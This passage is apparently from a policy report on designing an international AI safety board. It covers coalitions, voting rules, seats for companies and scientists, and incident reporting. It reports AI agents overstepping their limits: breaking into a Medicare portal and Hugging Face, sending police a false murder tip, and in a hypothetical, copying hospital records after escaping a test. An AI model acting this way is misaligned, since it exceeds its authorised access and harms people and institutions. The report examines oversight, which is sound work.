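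The allies would also depend heavily on their leader, the United States. In September 2026, a leading model was withheld from British testers for several weeks at Washington's request. Brookings reported that some Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models, but they had only a political declaration to appeal to.

Informal clubs generally give their members little protection against exclusion. In November 2025, President Trump said that South Africa, a G20 member since the group began, would not receive an invitation to its 2026 summit in Miami. An AI board could guard against this with a founding document that lists the grounds for suspending a member and requires the other members to vote on any suspension.

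A club could also leave out the United States and consist of the bridge powers, the mid-sized economies that Uppsala University (2026) argues should build frontier AI together. As a safety board, it would have few leading developers to supervise. Its main strength would be its members' buying power. If they all refused to buy models that their institutes had not tested, American companies would have a commercial reason to let the institutes test their models.

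### A club that includes China

OpenAI's May 2026 proposal included China. OpenAI's later request for American leadership is compatible with this, since the United States could lead a coalition and still invite China.

The case for including China is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. If the American and Chinese governments would each slow their companies only when the other did the same, a promise from Britain or Japan would not change either decision. A club that included both countries could at least ask them the same question, such as how many large training runs had taken place in the past year, and give each a reason to answer.

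But members would have to be much more careful about what they shared. Anyone who reads a detailed warning about a flaw in an American or Chinese model also learns how to exploit it. The club could circulate only the fact that a flaw existed and how users should protect themselves. Allies would probably exchange the full details among themselves, outside the club, and Beijing might then ask why it should report its own incidents to the club.

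Smaller members would instead worry that the United States and China might agree to let only companies already at the frontier train more powerful models. That would leave fewer dangerous projects to watch, but it would also protect American and Chinese companies from new competitors in France or India. Other countries would want a vote on such terms before they joined.

#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

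The United States and China have started to talk about AI without a club of member states. Ruberry reported that in September 2026 the United States was making tentative approaches to China, and that the two sides were considering a hotline to prevent misunderstandings.

A hotline could help if, for example, an AI agent running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered an attack or a company had lost control of its software. An American official could explain what had happened and help shut the agent down. The explanation would calm the situation only if Beijing believed it, which is one reason to set up the line and use it for minor incidents before a serious one.

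After a summit later that September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

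These talks could lower the risk of a war that neither side wants, but they would do less for other countries. If the same runaway agent also broke into a power company in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have to hope that Washington or Beijing passed on the warning.

### A body open to every state

Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which makes three requests. Companies should adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise. UN members should consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

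Press reports differ on who signed, particularly on whether France did. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September does not include France. Its 22 names are the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including two people from Finland. The President's Finnish-language announcement from the same day, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives totals of 22 leaders and 20 countries.

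| Region | Countries on the official list |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe, with Türkiye | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Gulf and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, United Arab Emirates |
| North America and Asia-Pacific | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. The call remains open to other leaders.

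The signatories are varied but do not include the governments with the most influence over frontier developers. Canada and Germany are the only G7 countries that signed, and Australia, South Africa and Türkiye bring the G20 total to five. The group is stronger in AI testing, since it includes half the members of the international network of AI safety institutes (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, whose Commission president signed).

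China also says it wants a body open to all. At a G20 meeting in September, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang called for an open, fair and non-discriminatory standards system and said open-source AI could help narrow the digital divide. Yet China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The 29 countries that signed its founding agreement make up about 15% of the UN's membership. Even if any state can join, some may doubt they would have an equal voice in an organisation that China proposed, hosts and probably pays for.

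The strongest argument for open membership is that any country can suffer from an AI accident, and any country with enough electricity could host a data centre. A government that helped write the rules has more reason to turn away a developer trying to escape them. Poorer countries would also hear about dangers directly instead of through a richer ally.

However, a body with nearly 200 members may be able to agree only on general principles, and open membership does not oblige the most important states to join. The immediate obstacle for the countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish call is American opposition to any new institution.

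### The American position

In early September 2026, just before a two-day meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, the United States asked the other G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that Washington was trying to prevent institutions that could write rules, rather than proposing rules of its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to attend the meeting in person, and Elon Musk by video. Canada had indicated that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

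The G20 ministers issued a joint statement covering pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026). They also adopted the Carolina Principles, which call on countries to invest in research, help bring it to market, and encourage the trusted use of new technology. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can and add new ones only for new problems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed.

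The ministers' text also contains language on national sovereignty. That language could be compatible with an intergovernmental board, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a supranational one that could block a release against a government's wishes. The G20 cannot bind anyone, but Stan argues that national regulators may still treat its wording as a guide to how far they can go.

Since then, the American position has changed more in tone than in substance. During the ministers' meeting, Curi (2026) was already reporting divisions within the administration in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Within weeks, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, after the talks in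 Shenzhen, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Washington therefore seems willing to discuss AI risks with Beijing and to work on technical standards, but not to accept an international regulator. Someone designing a board for the next year or two could offer it risk talks and standards work. A plan that depends on the United States joining a stronger body needs a way to operate until US policy changes.

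### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to work within these limits. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that it would use its G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The British government now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

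1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails would be the easiest to turn into duties. Governments could, for example, set a deadline for reporting incidents and list the kinds of access evaluators must have. The first is partly a research problem, since no one yet knows how to guarantee control over a system much more capable than today's. The fourth would be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

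Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists the meeting for 14 and 15 December, only two weeks after Burnham's announcement. Britain then holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement does not give a date for agreeing the compact.

It also does not mention a new institution. This may help Britain with Washington, since shared standards are easier to reconcile with the American request than a regulator would be. But if the members agree only on guardrails, each government will decide whether its own companies have respected them.

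A Politico report in early December suggests that the American and Chinese support Krasodomski considers necessary will be hard to win. As Enikos summarises it, Britain has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, while internal disagreements and tight deadlines make consensus harder to reach. The summary also describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which suggests it could start without the reluctant states. If those were the United States and China, the coalition would cover few frontier developers.

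Britain could try to get all G20 members to sign a short text on human control and incident reporting, and those willing to go further to accept an annex with compulsory testing. Any member that later met the annex's conditions would need to be able to join it without a new negotiation.

Britain is also working with individual countries. On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway under which they would share methods for testing AI and look for ways to make their international initiatives support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it creates no legal obligations, but it links Britain to Norway, one of the leaders of a call that Britain had not signed by 22 September. Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could attract governments that have no testers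 of their own.

### An open body with a smaller council

A board can give its members different roles. The nuclear and aviation agencies, for example, both have a wide membership and a smaller council that makes many of the decisions.

At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the outgoing Board of Governors designates 13 of the next Board's 35 members, chosen mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The conference of all member states elects the other 22, with seats for each region. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, all members elect the 36 states on the Council. Some seats go to the states most important to air transport, some to those that provide the most facilities for air navigation, and the rest to states that ensure every region is represented.

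An AI board could reserve some council seats for the states with the most frontier computing power and let the whole membership elect the others. The council would oversee inspections, and every state would receive scientific assessments and warnings. This would partly meet the demand for an open body without asking nearly 200 governments to approve each inspection.

If an AI board elected all its council members, the United States or China might lose a seat and stop cooperating. Russia lost its seat on the aviation Council in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, because too few states voted for it. Automatic seats avoid this problem, but they can outlast the reasons for them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the powers that the UN's founders chose in 1945. It would be better for an AI board's founding document to give automatic seats to whichever states meet a published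 measure, and to update the list every few years.

### How voting rules shift power

Many international bodies avoid votes by working towards consensus, as the Financial Stability Board does. Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and their decisions are independent. The probability that all *n* states accept it is 0.95^*n*, which is about 60% with 10 members, 36% with 20, and one in 20,000 with 193. Diplomats do better than this by adjusting the wording to win over objectors, but this often weakens the proposal.

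If a board votes instead, it has to decide how much each vote counts. For example, a ten-member board might give State A 70% of the weight, State B 10%, and eight small states 2.5% each. These invented weights might represent each member's share of computing power or of the budget.

If each state has one vote, a proposal needs six of the ten votes to pass. A weighted majority requires more than half of the total weight, and a double majority requires both six states and 60% of the weight.

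| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any six states | Any five states |
| Weighted majority | State A alone | State A alone |
| Double majority | State A with any five others | State A alone, or any five states |

When each state has one vote, six small states can pass a proposal even though together they hold only 15% of the weight. If the weights represent computing power, these states could order an inspection of data centres that are nearly all in State A. State A would probably refuse or leave, and the other nine could not put much pressure on it.

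Under the weighted majority, the other nine states have only 30% of the weight between them, so they can neither pass a proposal without State A nor block one it supports. Raising the requirement to 75% would help them a little, because State A would then need the support of State B or two of the small states. But State A would keep its veto, since no proposal could reach 75% without it.

The double majority gives the small states some protection. State A needs five partners to pass anything, and any five states can block it. But State A can block any proposal alone, including one to inspect its own companies.

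#### Measuring each state's influence

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure influence in a vote. In their model, states declare their support one after another in a random order, and the state that completes the majority is pivotal. A state's influence is the chance that it will be pivotal.

With one state, one vote, each state has a 10% chance. Under the weighted majority, State A is always pivotal, so its influence is 100%. The double majority takes slightly more work. If State A comes sixth or later, at least five others have already declared, so its support completes the majority. That happens in half of all orders. If State A comes earlier, the sixth state to declare is pivotal. The other nine share this remaining half equally:

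50% ÷ 9 ≈ 5.6% each.

The weight requirement depends only on whether State A agrees, so State B has no more influence than a state with a quarter of its weight. If the weights reflected budget contributions, State B would pay four times as much as a small state for the same influence.

State A and any five other states have at least 82.5% of the weight, and the nine states other than State A have only 30% combined. The same groups of states therefore win and lose under any requirement above 30% and up to 82.5%, so choosing 60% or 75% makes no difference.

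#### Limiting the largest state's veto

The EU's Council passes many laws by a double majority, which requires the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, so that one or two large countries can't block a law by population alone. Under the same rule in the ten-member example, State A would need three allies to block a proposal that enough other states supported.

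Another option is to stop a state from voting on its own case. If the other members recalculated the weights without State A, State B would have 33.3% and each small state 8.3%. A decision would still need six states and 60% of the weighted vote. State B's vote would now matter, because the small states could reach 60% without it only if all eight agreed. State A could block an investigation of itself by winning over State B and one small state.

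A board could also change what happens when members fail to agree. At the World Trade Organization, members adopt a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, so the losing country cannot block it alone. An AI board could similarly let its testers' finding that a model is dangerous stand unless a double majority rejected it. State A alone could previously have kept the board from adopting the finding, but it would now need five partners to overturn it.

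These rules would make the board more effective against State A if it stayed, but would also make State A less likely to join. A country with most of the leading developers might be willing to join only if it has a veto. The International Monetary Fund has a similar arrangement with the United States, which can block the most important decisions by itself because they require 85% of the votes and it holds about 16.5%.

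A reasonable compromise would be to let State A veto orders to its companies, but not the publication of a test result or a warning to other members. Even without a binding order, other governments could use the result to decide whether to admit the model to their own markets. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project also sets different voting rules for different decisions. The United States could win ordinary votes alone but would need partners' support to release a model's weights.

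#### Choosing what the weights measure

The formula for weighting votes can decide the outcome in advance. If the G7 countries weighted votes by computing power, the United States would hold 93% of them, based on October 2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues. In a worldwide body that weighted votes by population, India and China would each hold about 17% or 18%, and the United States about 4%. Weighting by budget contributions would favour rich countries, including some with no frontier developer.

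Computing power is the strongest candidate for weighting votes in an enforcement body, because it roughly reflects which countries could break the rules and which would bear the burden of obeying them. But it would reward countries for building more data centres, which fits poorly with a safety board's purpose. Capping each member's share of the votes would reduce both this incentive and the largest state's dominance.

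The formula also needs a review date, since states that benefit from an old formula have little reason to change it. International Monetary Fund members agreed in 2010 to give more weight to emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after a delay in the US Congress.

### Seats for companies and scientists

Companies know more about their models than most governments do, and they already take part in some of these discussions. According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and AI companies jointly pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. A company that helps write a testing standard can also point out impractical or easily cheated tests before the standard takes effect.

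Giving companies votes could let a minority of states overrule the majority. Suppose the ten-member board gave three AI companies one vote each and passed proposals by a simple majority. Seven of the 13 votes would then be enough, so the three companies and four states could overrule the other six states. If all three companies came from State A and voted with it, State A would in effect have four votes.

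Companies do vote in some settings. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately. The workers, whom the rules also affect, balance the employers' votes. An AI board that gave seats to developers would need a similar counterweight, perhaps from hospitals, banks or consumer groups that depend on AI, and a fair way to choose them.

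The International Telecommunication Union offers a simpler model. Companies can join its technical work and help draft standards, but only states vote on its treaties. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Prime Minister Burnham similarly wants governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI. A board could let a developer see a draft finding about its model and correct errors within a fixed time, without giving it a vote on the result.

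Scientists need independence more than votes. If a scientist had one vote out of 11, the ten states could outvote them. It would be more useful to let a scientific panel publish its findings without the council's permission, as the UN's AI panel can. Panel members would have to declare any work for developers, since many of the leading specialists work for AI companies or receive money from them.

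The panel could also decide when the council must meet. The Norwegian and Finnish call proposes an institution that would convene states once a model crosses a capability threshold, but someone has to decide when one has. If the states decided by double majority, State A could deny that its own company's model had crossed the threshold and prevent the meeting. If the scientists decided, State A could still use its veto at the meeting, but it would have to do so in front of the other members, who would have the test results.

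## Linking the board to other bodies and to national regulators

Scientists can only call a council meeting about a dangerous model if they know what the model has done. The first people to find out will usually work for a company, a national regulator or the organisation whose computers the model has entered. The board will also depend on national regulators to act on its warnings.

### When bodies overlap

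A developer whose model causes serious harm may have to report it to the EU's AI Office, to California and, from 2027, to New York, each with its own definitions and deadline. Answering regulators' questions may take engineers away from containing the damage. Duplicate reports also make the statistics inaccurate if two bodies count the same incident.

Regulators can also ask for incompatible tests. One may want an AI agent tested on the live internet, where it will work for customers, while another forbids this because agents have escaped from tests.

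Gaps in coverage are harder to notice than duplication, because they create no extra paperwork for anyone to complain about. The UN's scientific panel cannot assess military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, so a military model can fall outside both. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) links today's fragmentation partly to countries' different priorities and capacity to govern, and proposes a framework centred on the UN. This could reduce duplication, but it would not fill the military gap, which exists because governments chose to exclude military AI.

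States can also take a dispute to whichever forum suits them. In 2000 the EU complained to the World Trade Organization that Chile had closed its ports to European boats fishing for swordfish. Chile took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, where it could argue about conservation instead of trade. The two sides suspended both cases before either body ruled.

Companies sometimes seek out lenient regulators. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Less than a year later, Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI developer that could choose its testers or auditors would be similarly tempted to pick lenient ones.

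### Tools for dividing the work

Older institutions have found several ways to limit these problems.

| Tool | Working example |
|---|---|
| A lead body for each task | A WTO agreement names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the standard-setter for food safety, and two other bodies for animal and plant health |
| A shared secretariat | One secretariat serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals |
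| Observer seats | The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank observe the Financial Action Task Force's meetings and carry out some of its country evaluations |
| A common report format | Banks in more than 100 jurisdictions report foreign customers' accounts in an OECD format, which tax authorities then exchange |
| An information-sharing agreement | More than 120 securities regulators have promised to obtain and share evidence, such as trading records, for one another's investigations |

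Naming a lead body works best when others gain something by following it. The WTO presumes that a country applying Codex standards complies with its food-safety agreement, so the country is safer from legal challenge. For AI, the OECD could lead on report forms and the network of AI safety institutes on test methods. Regulators would then promise to accept reports in the OECD's format in place of their own forms.

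A regulator can sign the securities regulators' agreement only if its national law already lets it obtain the records and pass them abroad. The British and American AI institutes could not sign an AI agreement with the same condition, because they get most of their information from companies by consent. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to demand records, but would still need permission to share confidential ones.

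Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also suggest that a few countries run joint trials of their rules, as financial regulators do through the Global Financial Innovation Network, which lets firms test new products in several countries. Such a trial could reveal conflicts between two countries' tests before companies had to comply with both.

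### The board's national counterparts

In each country, the board needs an office that can be reached at any hour, can obtain records from a company and can order it to act. Few countries have one office that does all of this. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but cannot give orders. In the United States, the federal testing centre relies on voluntary agreements, California receives incident reports, and the companies do much of the remaining work.

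#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

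1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over legislation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

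An international board could benefit from the outside audits if companies agreed to share them. But if each company decides what its auditor examines, two clean reports may mean very different things. As Mascellino summarises them, the four layers also don't require anyone to tell the owner of a computer system that a model has broken into it.

The accord is at least public. The US government and leading developers had agreed on another voluntary framework at the White House in August, but its text is private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so foreign regulators cannot align their rules with it.

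#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

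*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration.

The companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds to regulate itself. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business. It answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. Under the companies' plan, no such agency would oversee the new authority, and the companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

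The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July when federal oversight still looked likely, describes three problems with the FINRA model. Companies that pay their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest as banks that paid for credit ratings before 2008. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body decide international standards. The article recommends that only funders outside the industry should pay to define what counts as "safe", while companies could fund shared testing tools.

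These objections are stronger now that the plan has lost its government supervisor. Still, a board could use some of the authority's work without accepting its judgements. For instance, if the largest developers adopted a common incident form, the board could ask for copies and add questions about any embarrassing information the companies had left out.

### Reporting incidents

#### A common form

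The OECD has done the most to make incident reports comparable. In 2024 it published definitions that distinguish an AI incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved.

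The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news stories. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an analysis of its data in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of this increase may reflect greater press interest. The monitor also misses incidents that journalists have not heard about, so a board would want confidential reports from companies too.

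The OECD's framework is voluntary and does not specify who must report, to whom or by when. Those details have to come from law or from codes that companies sign.

#### Deadlines in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports in days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026.

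| Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
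| California: "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Under the code, companies send national authorities a copy where appropriate. They update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company can therefore send a short first report before it understands everything that happened.

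California's definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent breaking into a foreign ministry without hurting anyone would probably not count. The state can pass reports to the federal government, but the law sets up no channel to other countries.

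In both places the reporting period starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can miss an incident for months and still report on time.

#### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website they run. Connect FM's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this more than two months later and that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

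The total delay was 81 days:

total delay = time to detect + time to report.

If "more than two months" means at least 62 days, Anthropic took at most 19 days to report the incident after finding it. A 15-day deadline would have shortened the total delay by at most four days. Even if Anthropic had reported the incident on the day it found it, the police would still have gone two months without knowing.

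None of the deadlines in the table clearly applied, since the tip caused no serious harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government websites and notified each agency. A board would still want to know about such cases, because a model that fills in a police form without permission might fill in a more dangerous form next time.

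#### Finding incidents sooner

Detection is difficult because companies run so many tests. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* nine days later. The search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed some in which the model also had internet access.

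Those transcripts turned up in August and contained a fourth intrusion, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed. The second scan found the same four intrusions and no others as serious.

One company's public report helped another find incidents of its own, which is a good argument for a board that circulates warnings. The board could also require developers to keep agents' logs and search them on a fixed schedule. With a weekly search and a 15-day reporting deadline, the police in Philadelphia would have heard about the tip within 22 days, provided the search caught it. Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion, so inspectors would also have to test the searches, perhaps by planting a few fake incidents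 in the logs.

The duty should also apply to official testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has published its own report of an agent that took an unsanctioned action during a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5.

### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

Governments already have rules for warning each other about dangers that cross borders. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. Its officials ask four questions:

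- Could the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. Every state has a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time.

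The WHO can also act on unofficial information. On 31 December 2019 its staff in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The right to ask still helped, because the WHO did not have to wait for China to decide to report the outbreak.

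The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days after it happened, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then any information that could help limit the harm.

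| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At least two of four questions, or a listed disease | A release of radiation that could matter to another country's safety |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" |
| Who hears first | The WHO | The affected states and the nuclear agency |
| Information from others | The WHO can ask the state to confirm it | Other countries can often measure the fallout themselves |

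An AI board could use the four health questions with small changes, such as asking whether the same model runs in other countries. These questions would catch some events that California's definition misses, because they don't require anyone to have been hurt. The board could also borrow the nuclear convention's practice of warning affected countries directly, which matters because an intruder may still be inside their systems.

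AI differs from both in that a company usually knows about an incident before its government does, so the rules need two deadlines, one for the company and one for the state. An intrusion also doesn't set off alarms across the border the way radiation did in Sweden, so the victim may never find out unless the developer reports it.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents released in parliament, which show that news of the breach travelled slowly.

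| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 |
| From that record to an email to the agency | To 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | To 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

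Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to the headline of a Gulf News report (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help decide how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had meant to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. A rule requiring a short first report would remove that excuse for delay.

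California's deadline did not help Australia, because nobody was hurt. Europe's deadline would at most have led to a report to Brussels. A simple directory of contact points could have saved some of the last nine days, and would cost a board very little to maintain.

### A hypothetical: from a London test to a Dutch hospital

In this invented case, a Californian company that has signed the EU code hires a London contractor to test an unreleased model's hacking skills. On 1 March someone leaves the test network connected to the internet. The model enters the appointment system of a hospital in Utrecht and copies patients' records. The contractor finds the intrusion in its logs on 10 April and tells the company on 13 April.

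| Who tells whom | Deadline under present rules | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor to company | Whatever their contract requires | The contractor may fear losing a customer |
| Company to the EU's AI Office | 18 April, five days after it learns | The company may argue that the AI Act exempts research, or that the breach was not serious |
| Company to California | None | Nobody was injured, and the damage was small |
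| Company or contractor to the hospital | None in these AI rules | Each may expect the other to do it |
| AI Office to the Dutch authorities | No fixed number of days | The Office may wait until it has checked the report |
| British government to Dutch government | None | London may not know, because the contractor need not tell the AI Security Institute |
| Hospital to the Dutch data protection authority | 72 hours after it learns of the breach | The hospital does not know |

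The hospital's only firm deadline starts when someone tells it about the intrusion, and the AI rules don't clearly require anyone to do that. Meanwhile, a criminal could use the same weakness to get in. If the hospital were in Singapore, the report to the AI Office would help even less, because the EU has no authority there.

Under rules like the WHO's, the contractor would have to alert a British contact point as soon as it found the intrusion. Britain would have 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify the board and the Dutch contact point, so the hospital could hear by 13 April, still 43 days after the intrusion. If the contractor also had to search its logs every week, it should find the intrusion by 8 March, and the hospital could hear by 11 March.

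## Judging whether a board works

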